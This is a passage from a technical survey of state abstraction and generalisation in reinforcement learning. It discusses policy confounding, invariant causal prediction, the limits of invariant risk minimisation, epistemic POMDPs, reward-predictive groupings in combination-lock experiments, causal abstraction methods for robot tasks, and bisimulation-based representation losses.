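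With PPO, the return in the icy maze at first rose along with the return in the ordinary maze, then fell as the agents committed to their routes. To check the cause, Suau and colleagues switched the remembered signal from green to purple, left the rest of the input unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the far end of the upper row, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 30,000 steps the effect there was weaker, and by 100,000 it had disappeared.

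So the networks learned to use the signal in the right place and then unlearned this, although the task had not changed. A lookup table with a separate entry for each history would have kept what it learned about those histories early in training. The networks lost what they had learned because they tend to merge situations.

Two other small worlds gave similar results. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column, but its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. Nothing is hidden from this agent, so policy confounding isn't only a problem of memory. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. It learns to infer from its location that it has the key, but the test starts it near the door without the key.

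| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | test return declines | declines | declines |
| DQN with a large replay buffer | stays optimal | stays optimal | stays optimal |
| DQN with a small replay buffer | declines | declines | declines |
| PPO with random actions added | no decline | improves | little help |

In the T-maze, the large buffer held 100,000 steps and the small one 10,000. Random actions replaced the agent's own 20% of the time. The remedies that work all give the network a wider variety of paths. Noise probably fails in Key2Door because an agent that starts beside the key will rarely wander to the other end of the corridor without the key. Random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough noise changes which policy is best.

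Suau and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they leave open how common it is outside such toy worlds. Exact bisimulation distances, which can be used to learn abstractions, take a lot of computation. One variant that needs less measures how similar two states are under a given policy. This is close to looking for a π-Markov representation, and they argue that it may generalise poorly to other paths for the same reason.

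### Errors weighted by visits

A successor-weighted model reduction also gives little weight to errors in states that a policy seldom visits. For example, a grouping could keep the signal at the start of the maze and only the location afterwards. Under the trained agent's policy in the ordinary maze, this grouping has zero reward and transition error, so it counts as a perfect reduction.

The bound that Mustakim and Lehnert prove for test performance avoids this mistake because it weights errors by visits during the test. In the icy maze (with the ice treated as a hidden part of the start state), the agent can reach the lower goal after a green signal and receive −1, although that goal always gave 1 in training, so the bound is correctly large. But a learner cannot compute it. A grouping that keeps the signal and one that drops it fit the trained agent's experience equally well, and the visits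 that would distinguish them occur only in the test.

### Keeping what holds in every environment

One approach is to train in several environments and keep only the inputs that have the same relationship to the reward in all of them. For instance, experience from mazes with and without ice would show that location alone does not determine the reward.

The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016 for ordinary prediction problems. If one variable causes another, the relationship should survive when something else in the system changes, whereas a coincidental correlation may not. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, apply this to reinforcement learning. Their environments share the same latent states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in what the agent observes. They make three assumptions:

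- Each observation can come from only one latent state.
- A variable can affect the reward at the same step and other variables at the next step, but it cannot affect other variables within the same step.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

The ancestors of the reward are the variables that directly affect it, the variables that affect those, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping exactly this set gives an outcome-preserving grouping in every environment of the family, including those the agent never trained in. The ancestors matter because a policy has to predict the return, not only the next reward. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but the return also depends on how fast both are moving.

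Their algorithm finds the set by using invariant causal prediction to identify the causes of the reward, then repeating this for each cause. It requires data labelled by environment and assumes linear relationships. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is unsuitable for images. For images, they train an encoder to predict rewards and future observations, and a second network to predict the environment from the encoder's output. They also train the encoder to make the second network's task as hard as possible. No theorem guarantees that this version finds the ancestors of the reward.

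The results favour the approach, though the tests are small. In a linear world with three variables and three training environments, the algorithm dropped the irrelevant variable, and its predictions stayed exact when that variable took new values. A linear predictor that used all three variables made arbitrarily large errors. In a simulated running task with two training backgrounds, the version for images predicted the dynamics on new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. It could not do so with only one training background, because nothing in the data distinguished the background from the parts that matter.

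In the hardest of these tests, a policy had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, and its input included a misleading copy of the state. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. Noise affected the true state but not the copy, which made a policy more likely to rely on the copy. Zhang and colleagues' method still lost much less return in the test environment than standard training on both training environments together.

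Even the right abstraction doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in the test. If the learned model's error is at most δ in training, their bound on its expected error in a new environment is

δ + 2L × W

where L limits how sharply the dynamics can change between nearby abstract states, and W is the distance between the distributions of abstract states in the two environments. New wallpaper leaves W at zero. A longer corridor does not.

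The assumptions also exclude the yellow rooms. In both red and blue rooms, the agent's position predicts the reward and colour adds nothing, so an agent searching for invariance would discard colour. Discarding it is safe only under Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the differences between environments never affect the reward. (Strictly, the icy maze is also outside their theorem, since ice changes the dynamics.) Searching for invariance can expose a misleading correlation that varies between training environments, but it cannot show that an input will become relevant later.

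### How many environments are enough

Two or three training environments may be too few to expose a misleading correlation. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an agent is at the door (y = 1) or away from it (y = −1). Wall brightness and floor brightness both happen to predict this. Each equals y times some strength, plus independent noise with variance 1.

In one training building, wall brightness has strength 3 and floor brightness has strength 1. In another, the strengths are reversed. Neither brightness has the same relationship to y in both buildings, so a search for invariance would reject both. But their sum has strength 4 in each building and predicts y correctly 99.8% of the time, so by the standard of invariance it looks like a cause. In a test building where both strengths are −2, the same prediction is wrong 99.8% of the time.

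The sum would fail in a third training building with strengths of 1 and 1, and no other combination of the two would pass in all three. Each environment adds an equation that a fake cause has to satisfy, while each misleading feature adds a weight that can be adjusted to satisfy these equations. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a threshold of this kind for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. In the paper's linear model, IRM finds the correct predictor if there are more environments than misleading feature dimensions. Otherwise it relies on misleading features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the correct one.

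These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more data from the same environments would not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more misleading dimensions than there are training environments. They show that the problem is worse when observations depend non-linearly on the features, because a predictor can then satisfy IRM almost perfectly and agree with the correct predictor on nearly all the training data, yet have almost zero accuracy when the misleading correlations are reversed. Several proposed replacements for IRM have the same weaknesses.

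This objection applies mainly to encoders that have to extract variables from images. The linear algorithm of Zhang and colleagues observes its variables directly, and Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that causal inference can provide guarantees in that case. The objection also concerns classification, and the non-linear result shows that a bad predictor exists, not that training would find it. Still, the objection makes success with two backgrounds weaker evidence than it seems, because a new background colour only gives an irrelevant input a new value, which is easier to handle than a reversed correlation.

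Ignoring an unreliable cue also reduces accuracy wherever its correlation with the target still holds. The best invariant predictor minimises error in the worst possible environment, so it leaves the cue out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the correlation is to break.

### A shared policy can exist and still be hard to find

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study how much experience an agent needs to find a policy that works across many environments. Their assumptions seem to make the problem easy. All the environments have the same states, actions and transitions, and their rewards differ only slightly. One policy is optimal from the start state in every environment, and an efficient algorithm can solve each environment separately. The learner can also query a simulator about any state.

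Suppose the learner must find a policy whose return is below the best linear policy's by at most a quarter of the maximum possible return. In the worst case, it still needs on the order of min(Aᴴ, 2ᵈ) queries, where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of input dimensions. With 4 actions, 20 steps and 40 dimensions, Aᴴ and 2ᵈ are both about a trillion.

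Solving one environment may reveal nothing about the solution shared by all of them. In a set of robot tasks, for example, each task might accept several goals, with only one goal accepted by all of them. A robot could then solve any one task by heading for a goal that no other task accepts. In the construction behind the proof, the possible paths form a tree, and the path that works in every environment is hidden among Aᴴ others.

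The result also applies to learning an abstraction. If some mapping of similar states to the same representation would make the problem easy, finding that mapping must take exponentially many queries in the worst case. A good abstraction may therefore exist but be impractical to learn.

Malik and colleagues obtain a positive result under the stronger condition that one policy is near-optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the start. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, the amount of sampling required becomes polynomial. Even then, for 20 steps, 4 actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their guarantee requires about 320,000 sampled environments for each step of the episode. This number is sufficient, and real tasks may need far fewer, but Zhang and colleagues used only two or three environments.

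The stronger condition also fits the Frozen T-Maze. A policy that follows the habitual routes and forgets the signal is optimal from the start of the maze, but not from a cell the agent reached by slipping. This difference doesn't show up in the policy's return from the start, which is high.

### When the policy should gather information

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that better representations cannot fully solve the problem of generalising to new situations, even when training and test situations come from the same distribution.

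Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through each enclosure's windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows works better in a new zoo, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo. The map contains all the necessary information, but the robot has not seen enough maps to interpret new ones reliably.

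Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. They start with a probability distribution over the environments consistent with the training data. Each test episode draws one of these environments at random. The agent isn't told which one, so the environment's identity is a hidden part of the state, and the agent may have to discover it by acting. If the initial assumptions behind the distribution are correct, a policy's expected return in this artificial task equals its expected return in the test.

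One test of this idea used pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item in each picture, lost 1 point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. A policy trained with DQN chose the same label for a picture every time, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess forever. Two modified versions did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of confidence.

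Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 80% and another 20%. If it tries the likelier label first and then the other, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. If it always repeats its first choice, it never finishes in 20% of cases. The best policy without memory is to guess at random, choosing the likelier label with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, in proportion to the square roots of 80% and 20%. This policy makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

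The same strategy works in the room with the door. Suppose the agent ignores colour, walks to the door and pushes, and turns the key if the push fails. Starting from the far position, it still earns the full return in an unlocked room, and it earns 0.73 instead of nothing in a locked one, because the failed push delays the reward by only one step. The agent needs an extra input, the memory that a push has just failed. Training in unlocked rooms makes this memory look useless, since pushing always works there. The agent doesn't learn to try the key in those rooms either, so that has to come from the designer's assumptions or from training in rooms with locks.

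According to Ghosh and colleagues, the agent can ignore its uncertainty about which environment it is in if a single policy is optimal in all the environments it still considers possible. A correct abstraction helps here because, if colour is irrelevant everywhere, the agent has nothing to learn about green rooms. But the condition is hard to relax, as Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in many of the possible environments and still do badly on average.

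Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP achieved a higher return than PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell below that of an untrained policy, but LEEP's did not. The theory behind LEEP covers policies without memory, which can spread probability across several actions but cannot learn from a failed attempt. Ghosh and colleagues also call LEEP a crude approximation to their ideal.

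### Robustness to many changes requires causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes well with a wide range of changes must have learned how the variables that affect its reward influence one another.

A simplified example shows how an agent's choices can reveal such knowledge. An agent stands at a door and can't see whether it is locked. It earns 1 if it pushes an unlocked door or turns the key in a locked one. Someone announces that they will lock the door with some probability and otherwise leave it as it was. An optimal agent pushes when this probability is low and turns the key when it is high. If it switches at 37.5%, it must be acting as though 20% of doors are already locked, because the probability that the door is locked is then 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The proof uses many such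 switching points to reconstruct the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect.

The theorem requires optimal policies for every mixture of local interventions, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as by fixing its value, shifting it or hiding it from the agent. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, these policies determine the causal model of every variable that affects the reward. If each policy is only within δ of optimal, they determine an approximate model whose error, for small δ, grows in proportion to δ. The weakest causal links may then be impossible to detect. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for all these interventions.

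This supports the objection to relying on training data. Data from a single environment may show exactly how often two variables occur together without showing which causes the other, and more data of the same kind does not settle that question. In general, an agent needs to know the direction of causation to adapt to both kinds of change.

However, the theorem assumes an agent that does well under an enormous range of changes and, in the idealised version, knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which one policy is best whatever the distribution of the environment's variables, so an agent that only has to cope with new wallpaper doesn't need a causal model in this sense. The theorem covers only the variables that affect the reward (its causal ancestors), the same set that Zhang and colleagues keep. An agent can therefore ignore wallpaper and still be robust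 in the way the theorem describes. An agent that records only the best action for each training situation won't be, because many of the changes alter which action is best.

For learned policies, the most important restriction in the 2024 theorem is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This allows classification but excludes the usual Markov decision process, in which an action earns reward by changing the state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that walks to a door or through a maze. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title claims the result for such tasks too.

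## Small test worlds in which the right grouping is known

In a world small enough to analyse by hand, an experimenter can test whether a good grouping helps a policy separately from whether the policy can learn one. To test the first, the experimenter gives the agent the right grouping, or a deliberately worse one, and then changes the world between training and test. Because the agent was given its grouping, a badly trained encoder can't be the cause if it fails. To test the second, the experimenter has the agent find a grouping itself and compares the result with the correct one.

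### Hot and cold from fifty steps away

Mustakim and Lehnert ran such an experiment with the game of hot and cold. The agent starts within 3 steps of the goal in training and farther away in testing, up to 50 steps in the main comparison. The abstraction keeps only the last k steps of the agent's history, so the number of abstract states grows with k.

Mustakim and Lehnert built the agent's policy from counts rather than by trial and error. For each k, they listed every k-step history that could arise from the training starts within a fixed horizon. They used the agent's true position, which the agent never sees, to count how often each move was the best one after each history, and stored the counts in a table. During the test, the agent looks up its last k steps and picks a move at random in proportion to the counts. If the table has no entry, all four moves are equally likely. Because the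 list is exhaustive, a lack of training can't explain any of the mistakes.

When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, tables with one or two steps of history led to many more suboptimal moves than a table with four. Beyond four steps, the number of mistakes rose again. Mustakim and Lehnert separated moves based on table entries from random moves, and found that with long histories the entries still gave mostly good moves. The extra mistakes were random moves made when a history had no entry. For example, an agent that starts within three steps of the goal can get at most three "warm" signals in a row unless it walks away first, whereas long runs are normal for an agent that starts 50 steps out. The number of mistakes follows a U-shaped curve like the one in Corollary 1, and this result does not depend on the corollary's flawed proof.

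When the agent was tested from the starting positions used in training, the number of mistakes fell to about two. This was close to the best it could do, because it needs at least two moves to find out which way the goal lies. It made more mistakes when it started farther away, but no more relative to the distance.

This is good evidence that an agent can remember too much, but weaker evidence for very small abstract state spaces. Even four steps of memory allow up to 4,096 histories, because each step has eight possible pairs of move and signal (though some histories cannot occur). The experiment varied only the length of the history, so it did not test the grouping into eight movement directions that makes the game look simple. The rigid table also exaggerates the disadvantage of a long memory. An agent that finds no entry for its last eight steps could look up its last four instead of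 moving at random, and it would probably do about as well as an agent that remembers only four.

### A sign that works at any distance

Mustakim and Lehnert's second world, the sign chain, is a line of positions with the goal in the middle. The agent starts on either side and immediately sees a sign pointing towards the goal. After that, its observations are blank. The agent starts close to the goal in training and farther away in testing, at distances the experimenters varied.

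Three abstract states are enough here: "the sign pointed left", "the sign pointed right" and "at the goal". An agent with this grouping takes the shortest route from any distance. Mustakim and Lehnert compared it with an agent that looks up its complete history in a table. As the distance grew, the table-based agent quickly became no better than moving at random, because histories of five or ten steps had never occurred in training.

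An agent with the right grouping can still fail if its training covers too few situations. If it always started training on the side where the sign points right, it would have no entry for a sign that points left and would fail on the other side of the goal. The experimenters also made sure that the agent kept the sign in memory. In the Frozen T-Maze, networks that had to learn what to remember began to use such a signal but later stopped using it.

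### Predicting rewards or predicting values

In both worlds, the correct behaviour is the same in training and test, so the policy can carry over unchanged. If the goal moves or an action has a different effect, the agent needs a new policy, but it may still learn faster by reusing the old grouping.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) compares two kinds of grouping. A reward-predictive grouping keeps enough information to predict the expected reward at every step of any sequence of actions. A value-predictive grouping keeps enough to predict the expected return of each action under one particular policy, usually the optimal one.

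Reward prediction is closely related to preserving outcomes. Lehnert and Littman prove that if a representation sorts states into separate groups, and the group alone determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next group, it merges only states with equal rewards and transitions. A representation made of arbitrary vectors can merge more states. Suppose one state always leads to a reward of 0.5 per step, and another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 per step or to no reward. The expected rewards are the same, so a reward-predictive representation may merge the two states, although an outcome-preserving grouping would not.

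When an agent groups states by their predicted values, the result depends on which policy's values it predicts. In one of Lehnert and Littman's examples, two states have equal action values under a policy that acts at random, but they have different best actions. An agent that merges them can't act optimally in both. Grouping by optimal action values avoids this problem in the original task, but may not in another task.

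A grouping that works in one task can fail in another, as Lehnert and Littman showed in a grid world with 100 cells. The agent has to reach a goal, barriers block some moves, and each move has a 5% chance of failing. A second task has different transitions and rewards. They reduced the 100 cells to 50 groups in two ways, using only the first task. One grouping merged neighbouring cells, which roughly preserves the agent's location. The other merged cells with similar optimal action values. Because these values fall with distance from the goal, it put two corners on the same side of the grid in one group. Both groupings worked in the first task. In the second, the two corners needed different actions, and the agent using the value-based grouping did not reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while the agent using the neighbour-based grouping reached it quickly.

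The pattern was similar when an algorithm learned the representations from data. Lehnert and Littman then gave agents data sets of various sizes from the second task, 20 of each size, and counted how often an agent found a route of at most 22 steps. Agents using the reward-predictive representation often found such a route with little data, while agents without any grouping needed more. Agents using the value-predictive representation almost never found one.

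### The combination locks

Lehnert and Littman's clearest test uses a lock with three dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 4, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states. Each of the three actions advances one dial by one digit, with 4 followed by 0. In the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step. The agent gets a reward when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right dial doesn't affect the reward or the other dials, so ignoring it preserves all expected rewards and reduces the number of states to 25.

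In Test Lock 1, the right dial is still broken, but the left dial turns the other way and the solution is 2 on the left and 3 in the middle. In Test Lock 2, the middle dial is the broken one, and the solution is 2 on the left and 3 on the right. The agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state by trial and error. Lehnert and Littman measured how quickly the agents learned to open each lock, averaged over 20 runs.

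| Grouping | Test Lock 1 (right dial still irrelevant) | Test Lock 2 (right dial now relevant) |
|---|---|---|
| None, 125 states | baseline | baseline |
| Chosen by hand for each lock, 25 groups | much faster | much faster |
| By predicted rewards in the training lock | almost as fast as by hand | slower than baseline |
| By optimal action values in the training lock | slower than baseline | slower than baseline |

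Grouping states by their optimal action values transfers worse than the grouping that predicts rewards because some of its merges depend on where the solution was in training. In the training lock, the combinations 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 (left and middle dials) are all four turns away from 4–4, and turning either dial brings the agent one turn closer. Their optimal action values are therefore equal, so the value-based grouping merges them. In Test Lock 1, however, the agent should turn only the middle dial at 2–2 and only the left dial at 1–3. Merging all combinations with equal values leaves 16 groups in the training lock, against 25 for the grouping that predicts rewards.

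The reward-predictive grouping records only that the right dial makes no difference, which is still true in Test Lock 1. It doesn't include the solution or which way a dial turns, so the agent has to learn the new transitions and rewards, but only for 25 groups instead of 125 states. This supports merging situations with the same predicted outcomes, though only as a way to learn a new policy faster, because a policy from the training lock would fail in Test Lock 1 with any grouping.

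In Test Lock 2, both groupings from the training lock are worse than no grouping. But unlike in the locked yellow rooms, where ignoring colour ruined the policy, a grouping that ignores the right dial can still represent an optimal policy here. The agent can open the lock as quickly as possible by turning the left dial until it shows 2, and then turning the right dial until the lock opens. Each dial turns in only one direction, so the right dial's position never changes which action is best.

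The agent can no longer predict when the reward will come. With the left dial at 2, turning the right dial sometimes opens the lock and sometimes doesn't, and the value estimate for that turn mixes all the positions of the right dial. The experiment shows that ignoring a relevant input can slow down learning, even when the agent could act perfectly without it. In the yellow rooms, by contrast, no amount of learning would help a policy that ignores colour and has no memory, if it must still open unlocked doors as quickly as before.

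The same caution applies to the value-based grouping in Test Lock 1. Every run started with the left dial at 2 and the middle dial at 4, so an agent that always turned the middle dial would have opened the lock by the shortest route. Any grouping can represent that policy, but Q-learning with the value-based grouping did not find an optimal policy. Jong and Stone's four-state example has a similar gap between the policies a grouping can represent and the policy a learner finds with it.

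### Locks made of handwritten digits

*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) repeated the lock experiment with a neural network that takes images as input. Each dial now has ten digits, and each observation is an image made of three handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. In the training lock, the right dial is broken, and the agent gets a reward when the left and middle dials both show 9. The correct grouping has 100 groups, one for each combination of digits on the two working dials.

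The algorithm for finding this grouping adapts the splitting procedure for small worlds to images. One network predicts the immediate reward of each action, and the algorithm uses these predictions to make the first split. A second network predicts which group each action leads to. The algorithm converts the second network's predictions into successor features, which are discounted counts of the agent's future visits to each group, and splits any group whose members have different counts.

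Lehnert and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the coarsest reward-predictive grouping if the prediction errors stay below the thresholds for splitting. In the experiment, some errors exceeded the thresholds and produced a few tiny spurious groups, which contained less than 0.5% of the data. After these were discarded, exactly 100 groups remained, and the grouping correctly ignored the right dial. Because the experimenters know how the lock works, they can check the grouping directly instead of inferring from the agent's score that it is right.

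The transfer tests used new pictures of digits and three altered locks. In one, the first action swapped the left and middle digits. In another, the middle dial turned the other way. In the third, the left dial was broken and the right one mattered. Three agents learned each lock, with 20 runs per agent. All three used DQN, the neural form of Q-learning:

- The first started with random weights.
- The second started with all the weights of a network that had solved the training lock, and continued to adjust them.
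- The third kept the network that sorts images into the 100 groups, with its weights frozen, and learned only a final layer on top.

The third agent earned the most reward during learning on all three locks. The second did worse than the first, so starting from the old solution hurt its performance. This agrees with the earlier finding that a representation based on values is tied to one solution. However, the third agent's representation was frozen and the second's was not, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap between them is due to the kind of grouping.

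The third agent's advantage was largest on the lock whose right dial had become relevant, which surprised Lehnert and colleagues because it should have been smallest there. Their explanation is that the network could still read the middle dial, so the agent learned to turn it to 9 and then kept turning the right dial until it received the reward. DQN started with values near zero, and as soon as it raised the value of one action, it kept repeating that action instead of trying every combination.

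The same kind of strategy would have opened Test Lock 2. A grouping that ignored a relevant dial thus slowed one learner and helped another, in locks where neither needed to read that dial. These results don't show how much harm it does to ignore an input that determines the best action. Lehnert and colleagues accept that in some other task the agent would have to learn a policy from scratch.

An agent that faces a long series of tasks may need more than one grouping. Lehnert and colleagues report that Lehnert, Littman and Frank had already built a model in 2020 that learns across tasks and uses reward-predictive representations to learn faster in small worlds. Lehnert and colleagues left combining such a model with the neural version for later work.

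### Robot tasks with variables that do not matter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated robots rather than locks. Their method, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), receives a list of variables, such as the positions of the gripper and the blocks, and must identify which ones are needed for the task.

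CBM checks each possible link between variables by predicting the next value of one variable with and without another. If leaving out the second variable makes the prediction clearly worse, CBM records that the second affects the first. It uses the same test to find which variables affect the reward. Like Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, CBM then keeps the ancestors of the reward, and it replaces the policy's other inputs with zeros. Several tasks in the same environment can share the model of how variables affect each other, so each new task needs only a new model of the reward.

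Wang and colleagues used five tasks. In Pick, a robot arm lifts a block to a target, and in Stack it places one block on another. In Series, the arm uses an L-shaped tool to pull a distant block closer, then puts the block in a container. In Cheetah and Walker, a standard simulated body has to learn to move. The researchers added 40 useless variables to each task, 20 that depended on the robot's action and 20 that were random.

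They compared CBM with five alternatives. Two were reference points: a policy that received all the variables, and an "oracle" that received exactly the right ones. The other three found their own abstractions:

- Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) keeps every variable that the agent can affect, as well as those that influence what its actions do. In Stack it kept two spare blocks and the useless variables that depended on the action. It has the opposite problem with a traffic light, which a car can't affect but has to obey.
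- Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) and Denoised MDP look for a part of the state that changes independently of the rest. Spare blocks break this assumption because the gripper can move them. Both methods put almost all the variables in one part, which TIA kept and Denoised MDP discarded.

CBM learned at least as fast as CDL, TIA and Denoised MDP in every task, and came close to the oracle in Pick, Cheetah and Walker. The gap was large in Series, where after 40,000 episodes the policy with all the variables had learned only to grasp the tool.

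For Pick and Stack, Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies after replacing every irrelevant variable with random noise. Only CBM and the oracle performed about as well as before. CDL's policy got worse because it had learned to use some of the variables that now contained noise. (TIA and Denoised MDP had not learned these two tasks, so there was nothing to test.)

Once CBM has chosen the right variables, its success in this test is almost guaranteed, because noise in an input that the policy receives as zero cannot affect its actions. CDL's failure is more informative because it shows that a policy can learn to depend on irrelevant variables even when it performs well in training, and that new values of those variables are enough to make it fail. The test did not include a task in which a discarded variable became relevant.

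### When an abstraction drops a variable the task needs

Walker shows that discarding too much can hurt a policy even when nothing changes between training and test. The task was easy, and every method except Denoised MDP reached an episode reward of about 1,000 within 20,000 episodes, even the policy with all the variables. Denoised MDP's abstraction had removed some of the robot's joint angles and angular velocities, which the policy needed to control the body.

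CBM can make this kind of mistake too. Wang and colleagues tested how well it chose variables when they told it which ones affect the reward directly. It classified about 96% of the variables correctly in Pick and Stack, and 99% in Series. The block world had 47 variables here, so 96% means about two errors on average. Keeping a useless variable slows learning and exposes the policy to noise, but dropping a necessary one can make the task impossible.

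In the appendix, Wang and colleagues report that CBM's type of prediction model tends to miss necessary links that rarely take effect, while the alternative type they tested finds more false links. A rarely used link has little effect on the average prediction error, so CBM may treat the variable as irrelevant. Losing this kind of variable may do the most harm to a policy that has to cope with unusual situations.

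### What the experimenters had already supplied

Most of these experiments avoided the problem of narrow training data. Mustakim and Lehnert enumerated histories. Lehnert and Littman computed the reward-predictive grouping for the tabular locks from the complete table of transitions and rewards. When they learned representations from samples, they collected enough data to cover every action in every state, and they left the effects of incomplete data for later work. Wang and colleagues recommend using data from a varied set of policies to break misleading correlations. An agent that has settled into a few habitual routes does not produce such varied data, so a method that finds the right grouping in these worlds may still find the wrong one when it learns from that agent's experience.

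CBM also receives a list of separate variables. It can ignore a spare block by setting a few numbers to zero, but in a camera image the block doesn't always occupy the same pixels. TIA and Denoised MDP were designed for images, and Wang and colleagues had to replace the two methods' image encoders with masks over variables to include them in the comparison. The two methods' poor results here are therefore weak evidence of how they perform on images. Wang and colleagues suggest extending CBM to images in future work.

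The handwritten locks use images, but each digit has its own place in the picture, and the network only has to recognise ten shapes. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of relevant dials, because the algorithm treats every combination as a separate group and cannot represent that the dials turn independently. Two relevant dials with ten digits each need 100 groups, and six would need a million. A representation with a separate part for each dial would need to distinguish only 60 digit positions for six dials. Lehnert and colleagues say that extracting such a representation from images remains difficult.

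## Simulated control with added noise and moving backgrounds

The DeepMind Control Suite is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a policy controls a moving body, for instance to make a two-legged walker run or to balance a pole on a cart. To study irrelevant inputs, researchers add distractions such as a list of random numbers or a video playing behind the body. The network gets no labels for the irrelevant parts of the observation, and in an image those parts aren't separate variables, so it has to learn its abstraction from the same experience it uses to learn to act.

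Many methods for handling added noise and moving backgrounds start from the definition of an outcome-preserving grouping. Some turn the definition into a distance between observations and train the encoder to reproduce that distance. Others train the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 370 combinations of task and noise and found that the distances added little.

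### Turning a distance into a loss

A bisimulation metric measures how much two observations differ in their rewards and in what follows:

d(x₁, x₂) = max over a of [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ × W(P(x₁, a), P(x₂, a)) ]

P(x, a) is the distribution of next observations. W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, which is the smallest average distance d between partners that can be achieved by pairing up their possible next observations. The definition of d is circular, like that of an exact grouping, but one can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

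Luo and colleagues prove that two observations that differ only in noise have a distance of zero in an exogenous block MDP, where the noise changes independently of the task-relevant state. The two observations have equal rewards, and one can pair every next state of the first with the same next state of the second, so the formula keeps their distance at zero.

The maximum over actions is impractical when actions are continuous, as joint torques are, and it counts differences under actions that no sensible policy would take. A policy-dependent version therefore uses only the actions that the current policy π takes:

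d_π(x₁, x₂) = |r_π(x₁) − r_π(x₂)| + γ × W(P_π(x₁), P_π(x₂))

Here r_π(x) is the average reward under the policy. In the room with the door, the best policy earns 1 by pushing at the door, which ends the episode. The distance between the door position and the end of the episode is therefore 1. The distance between the door and near positions is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the distance between the near and far positions is 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. The distance between a red and a blue room with the agent in the same position is 0. An encoder that reproduced these distances would ignore colour and distinguish all three positions.

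Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a method from 2020, trains an encoder φ to do this:

1. It draws two past steps from the replay buffer, each with an observation x, an action a and a reward r.
2. The encoder turns the two observations into vectors, φ(x₁) and φ(x₂).
3. A learned transition model predicts each next vector as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ in every dimension.
4. The target is the difference between the rewards plus γ times the distance between the two bell curves.
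5. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two vectors comes closer to the target.

The loss is

( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ × √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²) )²

The square-root term is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions. Training treats the target as fixed, so only the first term updates the encoder. The DBC code departs further from the theory by using Huber distances, which square small differences, and averaging them over the dimensions.

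### Predicting the next representation

DeepMDP, a method from 2019, needs no pairs of observations. It adds two losses to those of the reinforcement learning algorithm:

reward loss = (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)²

self-prediction loss = −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

R̂ is a network that predicts the reward. P̂ is a transition model that gives the probability of the next representation φ(x′), which training again treats as fixed. If both predictions matched the true rewards and probabilities, the representations would form an outcome-preserving grouping, so DeepMDP has the same goal as DBC. DBC's code includes both losses and adds the distance loss.

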